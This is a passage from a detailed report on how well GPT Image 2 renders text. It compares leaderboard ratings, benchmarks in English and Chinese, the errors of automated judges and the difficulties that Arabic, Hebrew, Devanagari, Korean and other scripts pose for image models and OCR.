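Arena called the 242-point gap the largest it had seen on its text-to-image board. For most of the previous year, OpenAI and Google had traded first place within a narrow margin. Text rendering had not been a strength of OpenAI's models. On 9 April, twelve days before the launch, OpenAI's best model was third in Arena's text-rendering category with 1,256 points. Google's best model had 1,292, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 55% against OpenAI's. The 1,512 score is from the overall board, so the difference between it and 1,256 does not measure the improvement in text rendering.

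Voters on Artificial Analysis also ranked GPT Image 2 first, but by a smaller margin. In mid-2026 it led Nano Banana 2 by 84 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 62%. The sites differ in their voters and prompts, and perhaps in their model settings.

The reviewers' results fit the smaller lead better. Excluding Ticong's two photo edits, which the text-to-image boards don't cover, GPT Image 2 won five of the eleven rounds that she and Caswell judged. Assuming independent rounds, it would win five or fewer about 1% of the time if its true win rate were 80%, and about 20% of the time if it were 62%. Eleven rounds are too few to show which site is more accurate, and the reviewers judged differently from ordinary voters. They had written the prompts and marked images down for a missing reflection or an extra menu bar, which a visitor choosing the more appealing picture may not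 notice.

The same difference limits what votes show about text. Suppose two models draw a café menu, and the better-looking menu gets a requested price wrong. A voter who reads every price will pick the plainer menu, but one who only glances at the pair will pick the one with the mistake, and both votes count equally in the rating. A category such as text rendering is limited to prompts where lettering matters, but people still vote for a whole picture. Arena introduced category rankings after analyzing more than four million prompts, and acknowledged that vague or malformed prompts can distort the results.

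### Standings in late 2026

GPT Image 2 kept its lead over other companies' models through the summer. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced that model's second place on 10 August. OpenAI then displaced GPT Image 2 with two versions of Images 2.5: Sunburst, which it recommends for precise editing, and Flare, which it recommends for fast everyday images. On 9 September, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI raises its own bar with ChatGPT Images 2.5* reported that the two versions ranked first and second on Arena, with GPT Image 2 third and Microsoft's model fourth. The new versions had about 3,000 votes each, against 78,731 for GPT Image 2, and Arena still listed them as preliminary.

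That caution is warranted because early ratings can change. In the middle of the year, the recently added HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was level with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 on Artificial Analysis, but it was 85 points behind on the later leaderboard.

| Board | GPT Image 2 | Compared with | Gap | Expected win rate for GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, overall, April | 1,512 | Nano Banana 2 with web search, 1,270 | +242 | 80% |
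| Artificial Analysis, mid-2026 | 1,339 | Nano Banana 2, 1,255 | +84 | 62% |
| Artificial Analysis, after September launch | 1,171 | Nano Banana 2, 1,124 | +47 | 57% |
| Artificial Analysis, after September launch | 1,171 | Images 2.5 Sunburst, 1,195 | −24 | 47% |
| Arena, art prompts, 29 November | 1,375 | Images 2.5 Sunburst, 1,422 | −47 | 43% |

By these figures, voters slightly prefer the successor, Sunburst, but would still pick GPT Image 2 in more than four of ten contests between them. In Arena's art category, GPT Image 2 was fifth on 29 November, one point behind Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 and 101 ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.1. The newer GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst was second, four points below the 2.5 version. Arena began counting image votes from its Agent Mode on 26 October (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026), so the November ratings are based on a somewhat different mix of votes from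 the April ratings.

Arena's November leaderboard also lists GPT Image 2 at medium quality, while Artificial Analysis uses high, which should suit small lettering better. A model's rank on art prompts doesn't carry over to posters and menus either. When Microsoft replaced MAI-Image-2.5 with 2.6, Microsoft's Arena rating rose by 79 points overall but by 91 in text rendering.

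## Benchmark tests of long text in English and Chinese

Unlike votes and reviews, benchmarks of text rendering have a right answer for each character, because researchers fix the wording in advance and give every model the same prompts. GPT Image 2 scores highly on most of these tests. It leads the most demanding one, UltraText Bench, where it scores far higher than OpenAI's earlier models and the largest improvement is in Chinese. However, the scoring is automated, and at least one picture with unreadable characters received full marks. On another benchmark, which penalizes unrequested text, GPT Image 2 scored worse than several open models.

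### The limits of older tests

Geng and colleagues released LongText-Bench in 2025 with their image model X-Omni. The score is the share of the requested words or characters that software finds in the pictures. According to *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image model, GPT Image 1 scored 0.956 in English and 0.619 in Chinese. GPT Image 2 scored 0.960 in English and 0.961 in Chinese, so nearly all of the improvement was in Chinese.

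The counting method is lenient. It ignores word order, so a scrambled sentence can get full marks, and it doesn't penalize extra words.

Strong models also score close to one another near the top of the scale. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports the same scores for GPT Image 2 and puts HiDream's model ahead of it, at 0.979 in English and 0.978 in Chinese. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) calls the benchmark "close to saturation" for strong models because its requested texts average only 120.3 characters and the longest has 482. The MOSS-Image team therefore built a test of 240 literary passages, the shortest of which has 444 characters.

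A model that scores well on short text may still score poorly on long text. HiDream-O1-Image beats GPT Image 2 on LongText-Bench, but on *UltraText Bench* it scores 45.56 out of 100 and GPT Image 2 scores 99.35. The benchmarks use different scoring methods, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

Another older benchmark, CVTG-2K, spreads short English text over several places in the picture. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, describes 2,000 prompts with two to five text regions each and reports that all systems got worse as the number of regions grew. In HiDream's results, GPT Image 1's word accuracy falls from 0.878 with two regions to 0.822 with five, while GPT Image 2's rises from 0.890 to 0.904.

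### The design of UltraText Bench

*UltraText Bench* (October 2026) has 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. They cover 24 types of scene, including shop signs, newspapers, receipts, web pages, forms, computer code and comic panels. Each scene type has three prompts at each of three difficulty levels in each language. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the prompts, and the researchers then revised them by hand. The Chinese prompts have their own venues, prices and conventions and aren't translations of the English ones.

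Every prompt contains the exact wording of four to twelve text regions and describes the surface where each belongs. The benchmark tests only whether the model can reproduce text, because the model never has to calculate a total or invent a headline.

| Level | English characters | English regions | Chinese characters | Chinese regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard) | 490 | 4.7 | 395 | 4.9 |
| 2 (very hard) | 1,023 | 7.1 | 627 | 6.2 |
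| 3 (extreme) | 2,387 | 9.4 | 744 | 8.4 |

These are averages per prompt, and the longest prompt contains 5,230 characters. A Chinese character carries more meaning and has more strokes than an English letter, so the character counts don't show which language is harder.

The scores come from a model judge called Q-Judger, which receives the picture and a reference list that the image model is not given. For each region, the list gives the exact text and its type, importance, relative size, surface and position on a three-by-three grid. Q-Judger returns six scores from 0 to 100 for accuracy, completeness, readability, position, layout and how naturally the text fits the scene.

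The benchmark reduces these to four. Text fidelity is the average of accuracy and completeness, text clarity is the readability score, spatial quality is the average of position and layout, and scene quality is the score for fit. The overall score is

composite = 0.60 × fidelity + 0.30 × clarity + 0.05 × spatial + 0.05 × scene.

The bakery front with 423 characters shows how this works. For one of GPT Image 2's attempts, Q-Judger gave 85 for accuracy, 95 for completeness, 95 for readability, 90 for position, 95 for layout and 98 for fit. Fidelity is therefore 90, clarity 95, spatial quality 92.5 and scene quality 98, so the composite is

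0.60 × 90 + 0.30 × 95 + 0.05 × 92.5 + 0.05 × 98 = 54 + 28.5 + 4.625 + 4.9 = 92.025.

The weights penalize serious errors lightly. If Q-Judger gave a picture zero for accuracy and 100 for everything else, fidelity would be 50 and the composite would still be 70. Position counts for only 2.5% of the total, so an otherwise perfect picture with every text region in the wrong place could score 97.5.

### Results for the OpenAI models and their rivals

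The researchers requested four images per prompt, or 1,728 from each model. They ran GPT Image 2 at its low quality setting but OpenAI's two earlier models at the high setting.

| Model | Composite | English, level 1 | English, level 3 | Chinese, level 1 | Chinese, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (low) | 99.35 | 99.73 | 99.36 | 99.32 | 98.61 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 97.00 | 98.82 | 96.82 | 96.46 | 97.12 |
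| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 91.45 | 97.72 | 75.36 | 97.60 | 90.81 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | 90.21 | 95.74 | 80.59 | 94.49 | 91.99 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (high) | 57.96 | 97.28 | 77.21 | 39.18 | 18.22 |
| GPT Image 1 (high) | 37.91 | 75.81 | 37.92 | 30.49 | 9.06 |

GPT Image 1.5 did well on the easiest English prompts, but its score fell by 20 points on the hardest. In Chinese it did badly even at level 1. On the hardest Chinese prompts, OpenAI's three models scored 9.06, 18.22 and 98.61 in order of release, so nearly all the progress came with GPT Image 2. The older models had the higher setting, so the comparison, if anything, understates the improvement.

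The lead over Nano Banana 2 is much smaller. GPT Image 2 is ahead at every level in both languages and on all four component scores, so no choice of weights would put Nano Banana 2 first. However, the gap is only 1.49 points on the hardest Chinese prompts, and *UltraText Bench* gives no confidence intervals. Each combination of level and language has 72 prompts, and four images made from the same prompt are not independent tests. The ranking of these two models on the hardest Chinese prompts is therefore uncertain. GPT Image 2 leads GPT Image 1.5 by about 80 points on those prompts, which is far too much for this uncertainty to affect their ranking.

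Five English images from GPT Image 2 are missing because of safety refusals, including all four for one comic-panel prompt. The benchmark's averages exclude missing images, but counting them as zero would lower the model's composite score by only about 0.3 points.

### Errors in GPT Image 2's pictures

*UltraText Bench* examines seven of GPT Image 2's pictures in detail, with enlarged crops. One is a street poster that should contain 1,546 characters. The poster and the street around it look normal, but the letters in the heading "GREENFIELD COMMUNITY NOTICE" are malformed. Q-Judger gave the picture 15 for accuracy and 85 for readability, and its composite score was 42.40.

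The score penalized a missing product name on a shampoo bottle much less. GPT Image 2 drew the product claims and a detailed ingredient list but left out the title, "BOTANICA — Repair & Restore Shampoo". No manufacturer could use that label, but the image scored 91.60. The title has only 35 of the 563 requested characters, and the score does not weight text by importance, so the omission lowered it only slightly.

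In a picture of a Chinese shopfront, the plate with the opening hours is at the bottom left instead of the bottom right. Q-Judger detected the error and gave the image 10 for position. The composite score was 68.90, and the low position score accounted for only 2.25 of the points lost. Most of the loss came from an accuracy score of 10.

The longest text in the benchmark is a page of computer code with 5,230 characters. In the picture of this page, a block of test code at the bottom right has deformed characters that are hard to read, but Q-Judger gave the picture 100 on all six scores.

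GPT Image 2 struggled with this page because the picture has few pixels and output tokens per character. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each character gets about 200 pixels, or a square of 14 by 14, even if the code fills the whole canvas. A low-quality picture of this size uses roughly 200 output tokens, so each token has to account for about 26 characters. The code might well be readable at the high-quality setting.

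Q-Judger's scores can also be too low. It gave another picture zero for accuracy and completeness, although the picture plainly shows messages related to the requested Chinese chat. The researchers chose these pictures to illustrate particular problems, so the pictures don't show how often GPT Image 2 or Q-Judger makes such mistakes.

### Why a score of 100 does not mean flawless text

Q-Judger gave 1,440 of GPT Image 2's 1,723 scored images (83.6%) 100 on all six scores. A page can score 100 and still contain visible errors, as the code picture shows. Q-Judger does not count characters. Its instructions list the qualities to assess and give a scale from 0 to 100, but don't specify how many points to deduct for a given number of errors.

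Q-Judger's settings make it less likely to check text closely. The researchers turned off its thinking mode and told it to return only six whole numbers, so it can't write out the text in the picture and compare that with the reference, as a careful person would when checking a page of 2,000 characters.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), who created Q-Judger in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, used it differently. They left thinking on and trained it to give verdicts of fail, pass or excel on 56 specific criteria, using more than 130,000 pictures labeled by 80 art-school graduates. Its ranking of 18 image models closely matched that of expert reviewers, with a correlation of 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones (1 would be a perfect match). The reviewers had given each picture general marks from 1 to 10 for qualities such as aesthetics. This agreement is therefore good evidence that Q-Judger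 can tell strong image models from weak ones, but weak evidence that it will detect a wrong digit on a receipt.

*UltraText Bench* does not fill this gap. Ten people evaluated the scores, but the paper does not report how well they agreed with Q-Judger or with one another. To settle the question, someone would have to transcribe a sample of the images and count the errors.

### From character accuracy to flawless pages

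The calculation for the bakery front applies to text of any length. If the model renders each character correctly with probability p and errors are independent, the probability that a text of n characters has no errors is pⁿ.

| Text | 99% per character | 99.9% per character | 99.99% per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline, 40 characters | 67% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Average level 1 English page, 490 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
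| Average level 3 Chinese page, 744 | 0.06% | 48% | 93% |
| Average level 3 English page, 2,387 | practically 0 | 9% | 79% |
| Longest code page, 5,230 | practically 0 | 0.5% | 59% |

At 99% accuracy, one headline in three contains an error, and a level 3 English page contains about 24 errors on average. To produce nine out of ten such pages without errors, a model would need about 99.996% accuracy, or one error in every 23,000 characters. Even allowing for clustered errors, 99% is too low for long documents.

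Some vendors advertise "99% accuracy" for GPT Image 2's text without citing a test or explaining what the figure measures. If it refers to characters, the actual accuracy is probably higher. At 99% character accuracy, fewer than one in a hundred of even the easiest English pages would be free of errors, yet Q-Judger gave full marks to 732 of 859 English images. Both figures could be right only if Q-Judger missed several errors on nearly every page it marked as perfect. Q-Judger does miss errors, but it caught enough of them to mark down the bakery sign.

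If the figure refers to words, a level 3 English page of roughly 400 words would contain about four wrong words, and only about 2% of such pages would have no errors. If it refers to whole pages of dense text, it is too high, since even a lenient judge found some fault with 16% of the images. The claim could be true of short signs, but a customer can't use it to predict the accuracy of a full menu or price list.

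UltraText Bench's score of 99.35 can't support the claim either, because it is a weighted average of ratings. The share of perfect ratings gives a rough upper estimate of accuracy. If the 83.6% of pages rated perfect really were flawless, GPT Image 2 would make about one error in every 5,000 characters, given an average of 944 characters per prompt. The code picture suggests that the true error rate is higher, but it doesn't show by how much.

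### Unrequested text and the low WeGenBench scores

*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict all of this. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested text rendering with 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese prompts. The requested text was short, averaging about 22 characters in both languages, but GPT Image 2 got an edit similarity of only 0.50, where 1 means that the text in the picture exactly matches the request. The open model GLM-Image scored 0.73, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 scored highest, at 0.74.

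GPT Image 2 draws most of the requested text but adds other text, which mostly explains this result. Liang and colleagues also report recall, the share of requested characters that appear in the picture, and precision, the share of characters in the picture that match the request. GPT Image 2's recall is 0.85, but its precision is only 0.52. For a request of 22 characters, that would mean a picture with about 36 characters, of which about 19 are correct. A second measurement, made with ordinary OCR, gives a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.50.

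Liang and colleagues suggest that the cause is automatic prompt enhancement, in which a language model expands the user's prompt before the image model receives it. They could not inspect OpenAI's system, but they ran Baidu's Ernie-Image-Turbo with and without enhancement. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.65 with enhancement and 0.75 without. The share of requested pieces of text that it rendered exactly was 0.56 in both cases. For that model, at least, enhancement added text but did not make the requested text less accurate.

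That share is also the better guide to whether GPT Image 2 can spell, because extra text does not lower it. GPT Image 2 scored 0.57, second among 18 model configurations, behind Seedream 4.5 at 0.59. This is surprisingly low for such short text, though part of the shortfall may come from the measurement, which counts a correct line as wrong if the OCR software splits it in two. Ten of the 18 configurations scored between 0.54 and 0.59, although their F1 scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.79, which suggests that the method limits the scores of the better models. Liang and colleagues compared their scores for aesthetics and prompt matching with human judgments, but report no such check for the text scores.

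The WeGenBench results are easier to reconcile with those from UltraText Bench than they first appear. UltraText Bench has no separate penalty for unrequested text, and its prompts specify hundreds of characters, which leaves less for a model to invent. A WeGenBench prompt may request only three words on a poster and leave the rest open. WeGenBench would have counted the unrequested "viral on TikTok" sticker that Canva's creative strategist liked as an error.

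The same problem complicates the benchmark's results for interfaces. Liang and colleagues report that even the best models score no higher than 0.55 F1 on English interface designs, and attribute this to small, densely packed type. But a convincing app screen needs buttons and menus that a short prompt may not mention. The models may have added these, as in Ticong's website test, and the extra text could account for much of the low score.

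InfoTextBench could help settle how much extra text GPT Image 2 adds to crowded pages. Xiang and colleagues released it in September 2026 with GlyphAnchor, a method for rendering text. It gives an explicit list of strings for each English or Chinese prompt and measures both precision and recall. It therefore tests for extra words, as WeGenBench does, on dense pages like those in UltraText Bench. *UltraText Bench* describes it as the closest existing benchmark but quotes no scores from it.

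### Conflicting evidence on Chinese text

GPT Image 2 is far better at Chinese than GPT Image 1 on both LongText-Bench and UltraText Bench. Li and colleagues also rank it first among 18 models, with an overall score of 64.7 for Chinese prompts and 65.2 for English ones. They give 60 points for a pass and 100 for an excellent result, so these scores are not percentages of correct text. Only GPT Image 2 and three other models scored above 60 for accurate text and for mixing languages, while weaker models often scored below 35. The benchmark comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen Image 2.0 Pro finished fifth, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

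However, overall scores can conceal a serious weakness in rendering Chinese text. GPT Image 1.5 scored 59.65 with Chinese prompts in Alibaba's test and 60.42 with English ones, according to *LLaDA-Image* (2026), which reproduces the English results. The same model scored 18.22 on UltraText Bench's hardest Chinese prompts. Most of the 56 criteria in Alibaba's benchmark have nothing to do with text, and a prompt written in Chinese doesn't necessarily ask for Chinese text in the picture.

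Alibaba has also published the strongest evidence of weaknesses in GPT Image 2's Chinese text rendering. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) compares six models on two prompts. The first is for a traditional painting containing the full text of the *Preface to the Orchid Pavilion*, a fourth-century essay of a little over 300 characters, in small calligraphy running from top to bottom and right to left. The report found that GPT Image 2 made the characters too small and got many of them wrong. The second is for a winter street in Beijing with two shops, a snowman with a chalkboard and more than a dozen pieces of text. GPT Image 2 drew the main shop signs, but the report described the vertical posters and small details as "largely illegible gibberish".

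Alibaba chose both prompts to showcase its own model, which it declared the only success on each. On UltraText Bench, however, GPT Image 2 beats Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro by almost seven points on the hardest Chinese prompts. Alibaba's report also gives no error rates and does not mention GPT Image 2's quality setting. Still, the essay is no longer than the easiest Chinese texts in UltraText Bench, on which GPT Image 2 scored 99.32. The reported failure is therefore a reason to doubt that a score this high means nearly perfect Chinese in every style and layout.

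Small Chinese characters are also a problem in UltraText Bench's images. One of GPT Image 2's restaurant menus, with 611 characters, has neat rows of dishes and prices, but *UltraText Bench* notes that the strokes and exact wording can only be checked in an enlarged view. Q-Judger gave the menu 100 for completeness and 10 for accuracy. Overall, 81.9% of the Chinese images got full marks, compared with 85.2% of the English ones, even though the Chinese prompts contain fewer characters.

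A Chinese character can lack a stroke or have an extra one and still be recognizable, so software that reads the text tends to miss such errors. *TextVerifier* (2026) measured the problem on Alibaba's open Qwen-Image model. Training the model with a reward for text that software could read correctly raised the share of well-formed characters only from 81.2% to 82.2%. Adding a reward for the correct shape of each character raised it to 91.5%.

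The study did not include GPT Image 2, so the model's rate of malformed characters could be much lower. But the study's result means that a high score for readable Chinese, such as GPT Image 2's 0.961 on LongText-Bench, is weak evidence that every stroke is in place. A designer preparing a Chinese poster for print would need someone who reads Chinese to check it at full size.

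## Other languages and writing systems

The benchmarks that measured GPT Image 2's text most closely cover only English and Chinese, and there is much less evidence for other writing systems. The independent tests in Japanese and Korean consist of a handful of pictures, and there are no known ones in Arabic, Hebrew, Devanagari, Bengali, Vietnamese or Yoruba. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026), the broadest comparison of languages, tested OpenAI's previous model, GPT Image 1.5, which almost matched Google's Nano Banana 2 in English but fell well behind it in other languages.

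### What correct text requires in each script

Arabic runs from right to left, and most of its letters change shape according to their position in a word. In كتاب (*kitāb*, "book"), the first three letters join. The third, a long *a*, never connects to the letter after it, so the final *b* takes its isolated form. Dots distinguish some letters, so a shallow curve is a *b* with one dot below it and a *t* with two dots above it.

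Ordinary software joins letters in a step called shaping, which selects the right form of each letter before drawing it. *Persian Pixel* (2026), a collection of artificial images for training Persian OCR, explains that pasting separate characters side by side produces disconnected, misshapen text. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) measured this problem in charts from SHAP and LIME, two tools that show what influenced an AI model's decision. OCR software had an error rate of 0.82 on the Arabic labels in the default charts and about 0.01 after proper shaping. An image model that generates letters as pixels has no shaping step, so it has to learn the forms from examples.

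Hebrew also runs from right to left, but its letters don't join. Five of them have a special form at the end of a word, including the *m* in שלום (*shalom*). A model that draws this word backwards puts the final form at the beginning, and any Hebrew reader will see the mistake at once.

In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the order on the page can differ from the order of the sounds. The word हिन्दी (*hindī*) begins with the sign for a short *i*, although a speaker pronounces the *h* first. The *n* loses its vertical stem and attaches to the *d*, forming a conjunct, or cluster of joined consonants. In the Bengali syllable কো (*ko*), one vowel sign has a part on each side of the consonant, so a model that draws only one part has written a different syllable or none at all.

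Korean groups its letters into square blocks, one for each syllable. The modern alphabet allows 11,172 blocks, and a very small difference between two of them can change the meaning. For example, 곰 (*gom*) means "bear" and 공 (*gong*) means "ball", and they differ only in the bottom letter, which is a square in 곰 and a circle in 공.

Japanese mixes Chinese characters with two syllabaries, often in the same word. 生ビール ("draft beer") has one Chinese character followed by katakana, one of the syllabaries. Without its long dash, ビール ("beer") becomes ビル ("building"). Japanese can also run in vertical columns from right to left, and the dash then has to be vertical.

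Vietnamese and Yoruba use the Latin alphabet but are harder to render than they look, because small marks can change a word's meaning. *MULTITEXTEDIT* cites the Vietnamese word *mẹ* ("mother"), which becomes *me* ("tamarind") without the dot. In Yoruba, *ọkọ* means "husband", *ọkọ́* means "hoe" and *ọkọ̀* means "vehicle". Like the bar of an "e", these marks are easily lost in small print.

### Line breaks, translated text and mixed scripts

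A page's layout can be wrong even when every word is right. Japanese has no spaces between words, so a line can end almost anywhere, but a new line shouldn't begin with a full stop or a small kana character. Designers often widen an English headline by adding space between the letters. In Arabic, this would break the connections between letters, so designers lengthen the connecting strokes instead.

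Translation changes the amount of text that has to fit. *LoGAN* (2026), which describes a system for adapting film titles to other languages, includes the film *Things Heard & Seen*, whose title has 19 characters in English, counting spaces, 24 in Greek and 6 in Japanese. The Greek letters have to be about a fifth smaller for the title to fit on one line of the same width. *LoGAN* also reports that Google's Nano Banana did better in English and often dropped diacritics in other languages that use the Latin alphabet.

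Arabic text runs from right to left, but telephone numbers and English brand names within it run from left to right. Adapting an English design for Arabic may also require mirroring the whole layout. An English menu with dishes on the left and prices on the right would normally have them the other way round in Arabic, but a model that only translates the words will leave the columns where they were.

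### Independent tests of GPT Image 2

*Visual Generation in the New Era* contains the most useful test outside English and Chinese, although the test is a single image. The prompt asked for a spicy crawfish recipe poster with ingredients, cooking steps and serving suggestions in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. GPT Image 2 produced a polished layout. Most headings and labels were recognizable and had the right meaning, but the smaller Chinese, Japanese and Korean text was somewhat blurry and harder to read.

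The blur is a failure of text clarity, and it hides whether the characters were correct. Large type was clear in all four languages, so the model can evidently render their scripts. A larger canvas or a higher quality setting might have fixed much of the problem.

Carat, a Korean company that sells access to GPT Image 2, tested the model in *We Tried ChatGPT Image 2* (2026). It asked for a Korean street at night and got dozens of signs, including correct ones for chicken and beer, a 24-hour karaoke room and vintage clothing. The prompt specified no wording, so the picture shows that the model can fill a scene with real Korean words but not that it can copy a given text. Carat also reported accurate Korean across a set of four advertisements for a skincare brand. It compared the model with Nano Banana 2 on 42 prompts, but the ones it published are for portraits, film scenes, fashion and sport,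 and none includes Korean text to render.

Carat also reports "over 95%" accuracy in Latin, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, citing unnamed community tests. If that means 95% of characters, thirty signs of six characters each would contain about nine mistakes, so either the figure is too low for Korean or the street scene was unusually accurate. The figure can't replace a direct test of Arabic.

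Press coverage adds little. Engadget mentioned non-Latin text in its headline, but its reviewer didn't test any. On OpenAI's developer forum, *Improving Arabic Text Rendering in AI Image Generation* reports missing letters, wrong joins and misplaced diacritics. The post is about DALL-E, an earlier OpenAI model, so GPT Image 2 may not have the same problems.

Local media may well have published reviews in Arabic, Hindi, Bengali, Hebrew, Vietnamese or Yoruba, but none has been found. For now, the evidence that GPT Image 2 works well in those languages comes from OpenAI's own demonstrations, such as the Hindi recipe and the Indian book covers.

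### GPT Image 1.5 in twelve languages

*MULTITEXTEDIT*, published in May 2026, provides a baseline from just before GPT Image 2. The researchers took 300 poster designs from the design platform Canva and made a version of each in twelve languages, for 3,600 editing tasks in total. GPT-5.2 drafted the translations and native speakers corrected them. Each task asks the model to replace, insert, delete, move, resize, recolor or change the font of some text. The instructions are always in English and only the quoted text changes between languages, so the design and the request stay the same. People also made each edit by hand to give a correct version for comparison.

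A model judge scores each result from 0 to 5 on five qualities: following the instruction, text accuracy, blending with the picture, leaving the rest of the layout unchanged, and script fidelity. Script fidelity covers whether the characters, diacritics and writing direction are correct and whether stray letters from other scripts appear. A sign that reads *me* instead of *mẹ* may keep a fairly high score for text accuracy, because the word is still recognizable, but it should lose many points for script fidelity. Before scoring script fidelity, the judge has to transcribe both the requested text and the text in the picture. Q-Judger skipped this step in *UltraText Bench*.

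To check the judge, one native speaker of each language scored 20 results, or 240 in all. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²·O_ij / Σ(i − j)²·E_ij,

where O_ij is the share of results that got i from the judge and j from the speaker, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The result was 0.76, with individual languages between 0.67 and 0.78.

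The paper's abstract gives 0.76 as the agreement on script fidelity, but the detailed account gives it as the agreement for all five scores together, so the reliability of the script score alone is unclear. The 240 results also came from all twelve systems in the study, some of which failed at most tasks. It is easier to agree that a ruined poster is bad than to notice one missing tone mark on a good one, so the judge may be less reliable for the best models.

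GPT Image 1.5 averaged 4.05 in English and 3.53 in the other eleven languages. Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 4.10 and 4.00, so nearly all of its lead came from the other languages.

Wrong letters account for only part of GPT Image 1.5's gap. Its script fidelity averaged 4.50 across all twelve languages, so even if its English was perfect, its average in the others was about 4.45, a loss of no more than 0.55. The average loss among the twelve systems was 0.88. *MULTITEXTEDIT* does not break down GPT Image 1.5's results by language. It publishes language scores only as averages over all twelve systems:

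| Language | Overall loss against English | Loss in text accuracy | Loss in script fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 0.86 | 1.17 | 1.55 |
| Arabic | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| Bengali | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| Korean | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| Vietnamese | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Yoruba | 0.43 | 0.48 | 1.03 |
| Japanese | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Chinese | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
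| Spanish | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Dutch | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

Hebrew did worse than Arabic even though its letters don't join, which suggests that joining is not the main obstacle. Writing direction and a shortage of training examples are more likely explanations, but the benchmark can't show which matters more. A shortage of text doesn't explain everything, since Yoruba has the least online text of the twelve languages but its scores fell less than those of Korean or Russian, presumably because the models can already draw the Latin alphabet. Yoruba's script fidelity fell twice as much as its text accuracy, as one would expect if the models drew recognizable words but left out the diacritics.

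These averages are a poor guide to any one system. The systems differed most in Hebrew, and the twelve include InstructPix2Pix, an early editing model that averaged only 1.23 in English. The benchmark has no Hindi, so it provides no baseline for Devanagari.

GPT Image 2's large improvement over GPT Image 1.5 in Chinese suggests that much of this may be out of date. But OpenAI did not include Hebrew or Arabic, where the systems lost the most, among the languages it highlighted for their gains.

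Arabic was also the hardest of three languages for a research model that edits text in photographs using reference drawings of the characters (*GlyphAtlas*, 2026). Without training on any of the three, the model got about 67% of edits exactly right in Japanese and Korean but 40% in Arabic. Many of the Arabic failures were partial, and failed edits were on average about two-thirds similar to the requested text. Arabic words usually have more letters than Korean words have syllable blocks, so the same error rate per character spoils more words.

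### Why software can't settle the question

Large tests of rendered text usually depend on OCR, which is unreliable in most scripts. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen systems on text in 158 scripts and measured how often each got at least 95% of the characters right. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did so for 95.3% of the Latin samples. Its rate was 82.7% in a group of nine scripts that includes Arabic, Hebrew, Devanagari, Japanese and Korean, and 7.7% in the other 148. Bengali is in the last group, but that average includes many rare and ancient scripts, so the rate for Bengali alone may be much higher.

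The results are worse for exact wording. In the group of nine, Gemini read 66.1% of samples without error. If it did no better on an image model's output, it would wrongly report errors in about a third of correct signs. However, the benchmark includes imitations of worn documents, so clean pictures should be easier to read.

OCR errors can also be mistaken for errors in the image. Kargaran and colleagues found that OCR systems given an unfamiliar script tend to output fluent text in a script they know, such as Devanagari in place of Gujarati. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) reports that one commercial tool, LlamaParse, returned Latin letters for every Hindi image. A flawless Hindi poster would score close to zero if graded with such a tool.

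In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, the OCR software had an error rate of 0.374 in Urdu and 0.236 in Hebrew, even on correctly drawn reference text. The paper attributes the Urdu errors to Nastaliq, the sloping style common in Urdu, and the Hebrew errors to short words. Posters and labels contain many short words, so a low OCR score for a Hebrew poster would be weak evidence that its text was drawn badly.

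*GlotOCR Bench* also leaves out the hardest layouts. It excludes sentences that mix writing directions, and it renders vertical scripts horizontally, so it doesn't measure how well software reads an Arabic poster with an English brand name or a vertical Japanese sign. Its scoring accepts a line transcribed backwards, which is reasonable for a test of reading but would miss reversed text, one of the most common faults in generated Hebrew and Arabic.

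Model judges carry the opposite risk. They may read the expected word instead of the one shown and miss the error, as Karamolegkou and colleagues found with altered Arabic text. A convincing test of GPT Image 2 would therefore need native speakers to compare the rendered text with exact wording chosen in advance, for far more than the 20 results per language that *MULTITEXTEDIT* used to check its judge.

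### Prompts rewritten before the model draws

Prompt enhancement, a suspected cause of GPT Image 2's extra text in WeGenBench, can also change a prompt's language. If the model receives the wrong words as a result, it will draw the wrong text even if it spells perfectly. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent 8,960 prompts in 15 languages to DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5, but did not study GPT Image 2.

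DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 rewrote every prompt in English. GPT Image 1.5 lets developers choose the rewriting model, and the researchers used gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. That model returned 52.6% of the prompts in a language other than English. About 1,400 of the original prompts were already in English, so it must have translated nearly four in ten of the rest. The share varied from none to all, depending on language, country and topic.

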